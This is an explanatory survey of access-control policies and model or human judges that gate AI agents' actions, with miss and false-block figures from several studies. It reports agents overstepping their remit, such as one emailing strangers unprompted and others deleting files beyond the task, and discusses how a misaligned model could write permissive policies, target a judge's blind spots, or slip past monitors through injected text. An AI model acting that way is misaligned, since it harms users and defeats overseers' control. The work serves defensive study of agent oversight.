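Most harms an agent could do can't even be tracked with a running total. The privacy loss of a query depends only on the program that answers it. *DPolicy* (2025) explains that the privacy guarantee holds against every attack strategy, even if the attacker has other information. The harm from an email, by contrast, depends on what the recipient does with it and already knows. Two emails to Harlow Timber might each be harmless but together reveal what the furniture maker pays Harlow's competitors, so no fixed amount of harm assigned to each email would add up to the correct total.

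Different harms also lack a common unit. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for money, lost data, interrupted service and legal exposure where converting one into another makes no sense. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much each action counts against its budget. A firm can use its past orders to estimate how much it would lose on a cancelled one. It has no comparable records for a leaked price list or an insulting email to its largest customer, so whoever writes the policy has to make up those numbers.

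## What happens when the policy itself is wrong?

Suppose the finance manager, while building the approved list, picks Harlow Trading instead of Harlow Timber from a menu of company names. The gate now blocks every invoice from the timber merchant and allows payment of any invoice up to £2,000 from Harlow Trading, a firm the furniture maker has never dealt with. The mis-specified policy is both too strict and too permissive. Ray's guarantee that no violation gets through still holds, but only for the policy as written.

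### Five kinds of mistake

The simplest mistake is to leave a rule out. In an example from *Agenra*, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report, once. The original policy allowed the agent to send only public data, only to Alice's address, and only once. The agent could still send her unrelated public text, because no rule required the text to come from this report. The designers added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes confidential fields. But an attacker could then have the agent run that tool on a different document, and the policy would allow the result. The designers closed that gap with another rule about which document the tool had read.

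A rule can also be too broad. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2023, Microsoft researchers attached an access token to a download link, meaning to share one dataset. The token gave full control of an internal storage account, which exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data. Mistakes like this are hard to spot because everything the rule was meant to allow works.

Rules that look reasonable separately may conflict. One rule might let the agent pay any approved supplier, while another forbids payments to any bank account that changed in the past month. If Harlow Timber changes banks, the first rule allows payment of its next invoice and the second forbids it. In Cedar, the policy language of AWS's gateway, the prohibition overrides the permission. That is safer, but the manager may not have intended it.

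*Agenra* gives a less obvious case. An agent is allowed to delete file A once and file B once, and the gate searches the agent's permissions in order, starting with the one for B. Somebody then widens that first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and has only the one for A left. The change therefore blocks the legitimate deletion of B and allows a forbidden second deletion of A.

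Some permissions are right when granted but outlast their purpose. The furniture maker might let the agent email an outside accountant during an audit and forget to remove the permission afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, found that in several production coding agents a user's approval can persist across tasks and sessions, so later actions go ahead without new approval.

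Finally, an agent may use a valid permission for something nobody asked for. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" error during a search, collected the site owner's contact details, and sent unsolicited emails. Whoever allowed the agent to send email presumably did so for a different purpose.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in the survey addresses such actions. One of them describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends, but an agent can act unrequested while it still validly holds a permission. The survey also notes that every enforcement mechanism it covers assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals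 with mistakes in writing the policy.

### How often are written policies wrong?

Most firms state their rules in English, so somebody has to translate them into a language that a gate can apply. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested how well a language model does this. They asked Anthropic's Claude to translate each of 372 English statements from an existing dataset into Rego, a widely used policy language. They compared giving Claude a single prompt with using it inside a pipeline. The pipeline split each statement into parts such as the actor, action, resource and condition, checked those parts against a list of valid terms, and then compiled and tested the resulting rule.

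| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all 372 statements | 57 (15.3%) | 187 (50.3%) |
| Correct, out of the 77 that both translated | 57 (74.0%) | 70 (90.9%) |
| Prohibitions translated correctly (of 8) | 3 | 7 |
| Ownership conditions kept (of 5) | 2 | 5 |
| Status conditions kept (of 9) | 5 | 9 |

The single prompt scored low mostly because it returned no usable rule for 295 of the 372 statements. Missing rules are at least easy to notice. The errors in the last three rows are more worrying because the faulty rules can still compile. For example, if a statement says that patients may see their own records, a rule that drops the ownership condition lets them see everyone's.

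Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy report that the single prompt got five out of eight prohibitions wrong (62.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The typical fault was also milder than the figure suggests. Claude wrote a policy that refuses everything by default but left out the specific prohibition. Such a policy still refuses the action, but if somebody later adds a broad permission that covers it, there is no prohibition to override that permission and the action is allowed.

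The pipeline's perfect scores on ownership and status should be discounted similarly. Ordinary code in the pipeline looks for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" in the English and flags the rule if it has no matching condition. This check is sensible, but it catches only the omissions its designers anticipated, and they leave conditions such as "during business hours" for future work. Also, a rule counted as correct if it compiled and passed automatic tests, which the pipeline derived from the same reading of the sentence as the rule.

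People also make mistakes when they write policies. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 public code repositories that use one of three policy languages, and ran each language's official validator on the developers' policies. The validators rejected 55.7% of the Cedar statements, 52.7% of the Rego policies and 40.6% of the OpenFGA policies. These figures probably overstate how many had bad rules, because a policy can fail validation for reasons unrelated to its logic. In one popular monitoring platform, four files failed only because a small configuration file was missing.

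Their system, Reparo, ignores the developers' policy and writes a new one from the repository's code, comments and documentation. Often no single file contains the whole policy. In one bookstore application, the only record of an exception for a particular publisher was a comment in the code. A different set of models reads the same material and writes test requests with the decisions it expects. After automatic repairs, between 99% and 100% of the new policies passed the validator, but many of them still made unexpected decisions:

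| Language | Expected decisions |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

The number of conditions seems to explain much of the difference. About four-fifths of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the tests in the other two languages depended on six or more.

Some of the disagreements came from errors in the tests, since reviewers found that between 3% and 9% of a sample of 390 tests were wrong. Other features of the method raise agreement. Reparo rechecked a test's expected answer when the policy disagreed with it, but agreement alone did not trigger a recheck. A gap in the repository's documentation could also lead both sets of models to make the same mistake.

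In one photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let a single named user view an album. The generated policy let any logged-in user view it, and all the tests were consistent with this broader rule. Mostofa and colleagues count this as a useful generalisation. They may be right, since the album's name suggests that it was public. But a dangerously broad rule would look the same, and agreement between models can't show which one this is.

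### What verification proves

In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) try to settle what the requirements mean before anyone writes the policy. In their example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream a track once it is out, and everything else is forbidden. A model breaks this text into small formal statements, each tied to one sentence, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves them one at a time.

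Ordinary code combines the approved statements into a floor, which is the set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which is the set that it may allow. For each type of request, such as users downloading tracks, the finished policy has to satisfy

$$L \subseteq P \subseteq U,$$

where $L$ is the floor, $P$ the set of requests that the policy allows, and $U$ the ceiling. A model then writes the policy in Cedar, and a solver checks this condition for every possible request, not just for a sample. If the condition fails, the solver gives a counterexample. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule, the solver produced a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The system also detects requirements that contradict each other so badly that no request could meet them all, and can send those back for review.

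AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the correct one in 178 of 200 test cases, against 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. It finished 197 of the 200, and all 197 passed verification. Nineteen of those, about one in ten, were still wrong because the floor or the ceiling was wrong. Seventeen of the 19 were wrong in the dangerous direction, because the floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy forbids.

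Results would probably be worse on real requirements, because a model wrote the English versions of these 200 cases from specifications that were already precise. On three real requirements documents, AutoCedar decided 268 of 270 requests correctly, but its vocabulary couldn't express another 46. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

The album example shows how a verified policy can be wrong. One way to formalise "band members may download any track" is to give each user a role and check whether it is "band member". Under that reading, a member of any band may download the album. No later check can detect the mistake, because all the later checks use the vocabulary the mistaken reading produced. The solver compares the policy with the requirements only for actions the requirements mention, so if the text never mentions deleting tracks and the model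 adds a rule that lets fans delete them, no comparison will reject it.

Verification therefore proves that the rules meet the stated requirements. It can't prove that the requirements are complete, because that depends on what the musician wants, and the solver can check the rules only against what the musician wrote and the reviewer approved. The invariants that Sistla and colleagues proved for Tether have the same limit. Verification is still valuable because approving a dozen short statements, each next to its source sentence, is much easier for a reviewer than finding the missing case in a finished policy.

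### Can a tool tell whether the rules ever forbid anything?

A mistake in a policy can produce a rule that never applies, so whoever writes the policy may want to check for such rules. Ray's Theorem 6 shows that no tool can always determine whether a rule will ever apply if the policy language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero.

The proof uses the fact that a machine with two such counters can simulate any computer program. Someone could write rules that simulate a program step by step as the agent acts and forbid something only if the program finishes. A tool that could always determine whether such rules ever forbid anything could also determine whether any program ever finishes, which Turing proved is impossible.

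Nobody would write such rules for a furniture maker, but there are ordinary reasons to lower a counter, such as letting a refund from Harlow restore part of the day's allowance. A language that allows this freely may unintentionally become too powerful to analyse.

Theorem 7 describes a more restricted language, in which a tool can always find the answer. Its main restrictions are these:

- Counters can go up but never down.
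- A rule may compare a counter with a fixed number, such as £5,000, but not with another counter.
- A rule about one supplier may use only that supplier's records.
- Any case that the rules don't mention counts as forbidden.

The daily cap and the revocation rule both fit within these limits. The analysis works because it can ignore most of the detail. The tool can treat all totals above the cap as one case, since the exact figure no longer matters once a supplier has passed it. And because the rules are the same for every supplier, the tool can follow one supplier instead of thousands. The check needs a manageable amount of memory, though it could take a long time on a large set of rules.

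Cedar is analysable for a different reason. It stores nothing between requests, so another component has to keep the running total for a daily cap.

Even in the restricted language, a positive answer is weak reassurance, because it shows only that the rules can forbid something. The tool will correctly give that answer even if the manager typed £5,000 when they meant £500.

### Policies written for one task

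Like Progent, Sapien has a model write a new policy for each task, but Sapien normally doesn't change the policy once the agent starts. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy requires the agent to list last week's transactions first. It then allows a payment only if the recipient appears in that list as a sender and the amount appears there too.

To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. A simple list of permitted tools, also written for each task, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks use the same tools as the task, Sapien's policies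 ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, and the list ruled out 32.4%. With the policies in place, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without them.

In more than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible, the harm lay in the content of a permitted action, such as the text of a report, or came from instructions that the user had told the agent to follow. In others, the model had written a looser rule than it could have. For example, one policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who the new recipient could be. Loose rules like this accounted for 16% of the remaining attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. The model also wrote rules that were too tight. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", which the user had given, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

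In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the agent write rules for itself. They read 2,116 statements in the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Of the rules that a computer could check by watching files and commands, 73.6% depended on facts about the project or the task that were missing from the rule. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" leaves out the command that runs the tests, which an agent working on the project usually knows. ActPlane enforces the agent's rules in the operating system. The agent can add restrictions, but it can't weaken any that were in place before it started.

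In a test of 38 such rules, ActPlane's versions caught 77.2% of 114 violations. They also caused 18 errors in 76 runs that complied with the rules, 17 of them because a rule was too broad. After seeing the missed violations, a model revised its rules once, which raised detection to 94.7%. Zheng and colleagues measured this on the same runs, so the higher figure shows that the rules are easy to repair, but not that they would catch new violations.

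They also ran 361 workplace tasks that can't be finished without doing something unsafe, such as copying out passwords. A model read each task's description and wrote the rules before the agent began. Without the rules, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and the rules prevented this in 78 of them. The rules also fired in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without them. This test is probably easier than ordinary work, because a description that asks for something unsafe often names what the rule should forbid.

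### A model constraining a model

Tiffany and colleagues consider the objection that having one unreliable model write the rules for another only moves the unreliability from the action to the rule. They give two replies. First, the model that writes the policy sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and it finishes before the agent reads any untrusted material, so an injected instruction cannot reach it. Second, turning one request into one policy is a small, well-defined job that leaves less room for drift than a task of fifty steps.

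The first reply seems right against prompt injection, with one exception. When the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", nobody can write the full policy until the agent has fetched the list. Sapien therefore leaves a hole in the policy and has the model fill it from the fetched page. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the choice of tasks to that page, and that an attacker who can edit the list could simply add a task to it. Their argument is fair for a private list but less convincing for a page that many people can edit, and in their own security tests they assume that a hole filled from such a page permits everything.

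The replies show that honest mistakes in a policy should be rarer, but not that they disappear. The loose and tight rules above are examples of such mistakes. But an error in a rule is easier to deal with than an error in an action, because someone can read the rule, test it or run a solver on it before anything happens. Sapien gives up some of this advantage by design, since it is meant to avoid having people write or audit policies.

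Neither reply covers a model that has the wrong aims. Sapien's threat model assumes that the policy-writing model is properly trained and uncompromised, and in the experiments the same model wrote the policy and acted as the agent. If that model were pursuing its own ends, it could write a policy that permits them. ActPlane is safer here because a dishonest agent can only decline to restrict itself, and every rule from a higher authority still applies. But someone else has to write those rules, and may know less about the task than the agent does.

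### Incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt the assumption behind all of this, that a complete policy exists and the difficulty lies in writing it down. They draw on a standard view in the economics of contracts, that no contract says what each party should do in every circumstance. People can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee is costly, and courts can't verify some conditions. Contracts still work because courts, customs and shared expectations settle what the contracts leave out.

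A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, though no contract mentions vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make this argument about the objectives that designers give to AI systems. It also applies to a gate's policy, because the policy is a written text that has to cover situations its writers never considered.

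A defender of gates can reply that the policy doesn't have to cover every case as long as the gate refuses whatever the policy leaves out, an approach called default deny. There is good evidence that the opposite approach, listing what is forbidden, works badly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps, depending on the type of bypass.

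The drawback is that the gate also blocks good actions that nobody anticipated. In one of Sapien's comparison runs, the agent had to complete a to-do list it received by email. The model that wrote the simple list of permitted tools had left out sending email because the user hadn't asked for it. One of the to-do items required a reply, so the task failed. When actions are programs, blocking some good ones is unavoidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the statement in its title, so a gate that runs only certified programs will always block some safe ones.

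Default deny also doesn't protect against permissions that are too broad. The furniture maker's policy doesn't mention duplicates, for example. If Harlow sends invoice 2217 twice by mistake, the agent can pay £1,840 twice and stay under the daily cap. The manager can add a rule that no invoice number gets paid twice, but that rule will miss a copy with a new number and block the second half of a bill Harlow agreed to take in instalments. A bookkeeper would handle both cases without a rule, by looking at the invoices and perhaps ringing Harlow. The gate could hold doubtful payments for a person or a model to check, but it would then depend on the reviewer's judgement.

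## Does it help to let a model or a person judge each action?

Suppose the finance manager adds a rule that the agent must never send personal data to a supplier. An ordinary program can search an email for phone numbers and dates of birth, but it will let through "Priya can't sign for the timber on Thursday, she's back in hospital". Applying the rule requires understanding the email. A judge is a model that decides whether an action breaks a rule that an ordinary program can't check. A person can do the same job, and many agents already ask their users to approve actions one at a time.

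Both models and people make mistakes when they review actions. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of violating actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops.

### The best possible trade-off

A judge typically gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Ray's Theorem 2 concerns how good this trade-off can get. Let $I$ be the information that the judge has about an action, $\alpha$ its false-block rate and $\beta$ its miss rate. Then every judge that uses only $I$ satisfies

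$$\alpha \;\geq\; \mathrm{roc}_I(\beta),$$

where $\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta)$ is the lowest false-block rate that any rule based on $I$ can achieve while missing at most a share $\beta$ of violations. The inequality is true by definition. The real content, which goes back to Neyman and Pearson in 1933, is a description of the rule that reaches the limit. It compares how common each kind of input is among violations and among permitted actions, and blocks the kinds with the highest ratio first.

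A small example with invented numbers shows why this works. Imagine a judge that can distinguish only three kinds of email:

| What the judge can see | Share of violating emails | Share of permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| A personal phone number | 60% | 2% |
| A person's name but no number | 35% | 18% |
| Neither | 5% | 80% |

If the judge blocks only the emails in the top row, it misses 40% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted emails. If it blocks the top two rows, it misses 5% and wrongly blocks 20%. Blocking the top row and a random half of the middle row gives rates halfway between these. A second model, a better prompt or a vote among five judges can't do better if they can distinguish only the same three kinds of email, because they can only change how often they block each row.

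Real judges fall short of the limit, so there is usually room to improve them. Ray gave 23 models 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals, and asked them to rate the risk of each from 0 to 100. Such scores can be measured by the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted request, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The 23 judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. Averaging the scores of three judges gave 0.839, against 0.814 for the best of the three, a small gain that could be due to chance.

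The test was rather unfair to the judges because they saw the instructions without context. "Send $50 to this account" may be an attack or an ordinary request, depending on who asked.

### New information

Extra information can improve the limit but can't make it worse, since a rule doesn't have to use it. For example, if the gate can look up whether the person named in an email is the supplier's own contact, it can separate many of the permitted emails in the middle row from the violations.

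Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair were identical, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other from untrusted text. When Ray gave the judging models the source of each instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

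Stronger evidence comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, who built an approval system called Caper. Like Tether, it runs each command on a copy of the agent's workspace and records the effects, but a model then decides whether those effects fit the user's task. The test used 102 dangerous tasks, in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. The same model acted as approver throughout, with different information:

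| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The whole dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The whole dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading the dialogue made the approver stricter, which reduced harm but increased false blocks. Seeing predicted effects reduced harm further but left false blocks unchanged. Only seeing observed effects reduced both. These tasks suit Caper well, because a deleted file is easy to see in a report of effects and no attacker tried to disguise the damage. Still, false blocks fell from 61.8% to 1.0%, far more than one would expect from adjusting a threshold.

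In the last row, the approver did better without the dialogue, which is a little surprising. Theorem 2 covers only the best possible use of information, and a real model can use extra text badly.

### Misses over a long run

A low miss rate can still produce a high chance of failure if the agent acts many times. Let $q$ be the share of proposed actions that violate the rule, and $H$ the number of actions in a run. Each action has a probability $q\beta$ of being a violation that the judge misses. If the actions are independent, the probability that no violation gets through is $(1 - q\beta)^H$, so the probability of at least one miss is

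$$R = 1 - (1 - q\beta)^H.$$

Suppose 1% of proposals are violations, the judge misses 5% of those, and the run has 1,000 actions. Then $q\beta$ is 0.0005 and

$$R = 1 - 0.9995^{1000} \approx 0.39.$$

A judge that catches 95% of violations has a 39% chance of letting at least one through. To reduce that chance to 5%, the judge would need to catch about 99.5% of violations.

Independence means that you can't use one action to predict whether the next will be a violation or whether the judge will miss it. Real errors probably cluster. Suppose the judge misses every violation in 5% of runs, perhaps because the invoices in those runs are in Polish, and misses none in the others. Its overall miss rate is still 5%, but $R$, the chance of at least one miss in a run, falls from 39% to about 5%, while about ten violations get through in each bad run. The average is half a missed violation per run in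 both cases, so clustering helps if a single miss would be a disaster and hurts if each further miss does more damage than the last. Whatever the correlation, $R$ can't exceed $Hq\beta$, which here is 50%.

How much a second judge helps also depends on how correlated the two judges' errors are. Suppose each judge misses 5% of violations, and the gate blocks an action if either objects. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25% of violations, and the chance of a miss over 1,000 actions drops from 39% to 2.5%. If they miss the same violations, the second judge adds nothing. Ray gives bounds for the cases in between. Two models trained on similar text may well be closer to the second case than the first.

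The formula also takes $q$ and $\beta$ as fixed, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. A model with wrong aims might propose violations much more often. If every proposal were a violation, a judge with a 5% miss rate would be more likely than not to have missed one by the 14th. The model could also concentrate on the kinds of violation that the judge is worst at recognising, for which the miss rate would be higher than 5%.

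### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Ray's Theorem 4 describes how to set the threshold so that the chance of an unsafe run is at most some target $\delta$. The deployer collects $n$ known violations, has the judge score them, and lists the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

$$\left\lfloor (n+1)\,\frac{\delta}{H} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The gate blocks everything that scores at or above the threshold, so only the few known violations below it would get through. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, and it doesn't require the errors in a run to be independent.

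If the position rounds down to zero, there is no score to use as the threshold, so the gate has to block everything. This happened to all 23 judges when Ray set a target of 5% for single actions. Ray used half of the 35 violations to set the threshold and the rest to test it. With only 17 or 18 examples to set the threshold, the position is 0.9 or 0.95, which rounds down to zero however good the judge is. At a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78.0% of permitted requests.

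A shortage of examples caused the 5% result, and 19 violations would have been enough to avoid it. But for a run of 1,000 actions, the same formula requires 19,999 examples. Ray also proves a version that treats each whole run as one example, which removes the factor of $H$, so 19 recorded runs could be enough. Somebody would have to label every violation in those runs, though, and future runs would have to resemble them.

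That last condition excludes the cases that matter most for security. The theorem assumes that future violations are like draws from the same source as the examples, but an attacker, or a model with wrong aims, has good reason to produce violations unlike any the deployer has collected. Judges can also be misled by text in the material they read, such as a false note that an administrator has already approved the action.

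### Judges in commercial use

In November 2026, Google released a preview of a judge for its customers' agents, called "semantic governance policies". According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a language model compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules the customer writes in plain English. The call must pass both checks.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The agent has one rule, which is that unreleased quarterly results may be sent only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the firm's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When hidden text in a document tells the agent to delete some drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

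The documentation gives setup times but no miss or false-block rates. Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period in which the judge records its verdicts without enforcing them. The judge doesn't check responses that the model streams (sends piece by piece as it writes them), so an agent that streams doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

Some of Google's sample rules, such as the one that forbids automatic refunds above $75, don't need a judge. An ordinary gate can compare two numbers without error, so using a language model for this only adds a chance of getting it wrong.

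Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives much more detail about the judge that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without being checked by the judge. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or tool results, which might contain injected instructions. Showing it both made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

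The judge works in two stages. A fast check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

| | False blocks (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
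| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more violations through. This is probably worthwhile for a coding assistant that makes hundreds of calls a day, since a false-block rate of 8.5% would stop it every few minutes. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

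Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic achieved this mainly by giving the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The same article reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the test shows little about how well the judge works.

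### Rules that nobody stated

An outside test gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The three tools' judges approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond what the task permitted. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and none blocked forbidden actions at a significantly different rate from permitted ones.

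The reason was mostly missing information. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. The request doesn't mention this, so the judge lets the agent delete a colleague's files. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the judges review the same actions again:

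| Judge | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The figures for the original request differ a little from the live ones because the judges don't always repeat their verdicts.)

Both kinds of error fell, as they did when Caper's approver saw the observed effects. Using a stronger model did not have the same effect. Codex's judge missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions with a stronger model, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

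These miss rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous and the samples are small, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code. The improvement is a best case, since Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the right restriction first, as would anyone writing a policy for a gate.

Even when the scope is stated, a judge may weigh a rule against other factors. In one run, Codex's judge rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In explaining nearly all of these approvals, it mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A mechanical gate would have refused every action it recognised as forbidden.

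When the agents themselves received the added sentence and started the tasks over, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. For an honest agent, stating the rule may help more than adding a judge. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with an agent that was trying to break the rule.

### People as judges

Anthropic built auto mode largely because users were approving almost every permission request. They accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August article. Many had stopped reviewing commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

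If 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, the program replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

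The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode caught 937, or 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is often called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's counts also show that using both reviewers would have helped little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding the testers would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people too, and such correlated errors make a second judge less useful.

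Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and the testers were working on somebody else's code with nothing of their own at risk. People would probably be more careful with their own files, though it is hard to believe this would close such a large gap. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their mode and may choose differently for risky work. Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

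People might judge requests better if the requests contained more information. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who reviewed an agent's requests and made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in ways that depended on earlier steps, like the `report.csv` that contained raw invoice rows. Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The fullest, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, had the same facts as a chronological log but linked them into a statement of their combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

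| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of arranging them better is uncertain. After adjustment, the Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may be no effect. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and they assumed that the Ledger's statements were always correct. In use, those statements would come from a monitor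 that sometimes misses things.

Even with the Ledger, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and their task was easier than ordinary work. Half of the requests were unsafe and each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so they had good reason to stay alert and little time to get tired. This may partly explain why volunteers who saw only a short description still refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands hidden among routine ones.

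Better displays also take time to review. At 33 seconds each, a hundred approvals a day would take the finance manager 55 minutes, and the hundredth would probably get less thought than the first. People seem to use their judgement more on bigger decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. The manager would probably do more good by checking the few payments above £2,000 against the original orders than by approving every email.

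## What does the agent do after it is refused?

Harlow Timber has already received £3,740 today when the agent proposes to pay it another £1,500. The gate blocks the payment because it would break the £5,000 daily cap. The agent might now propose a smaller payment, ask the finance manager, or email Harlow to promise money that isn't coming. The formula for misses over a long run leaves out this choice, because it treats the share of the agent's proposals that are violations as fixed. But a refusal gives the agent new information, which can change everything it proposes afterwards.

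### Two agents with identical logs

Ray's Proposition 2 shows why this matters for testing. In its example, two agents, A and B, each propose two actions. The first action is a violation with probability $q$. If the gate allows it, the second action is always permitted. The judge gives every action the same risk score, so the scores carry no information. If the gate blocks nothing, A and B behave identically and leave the same logs.

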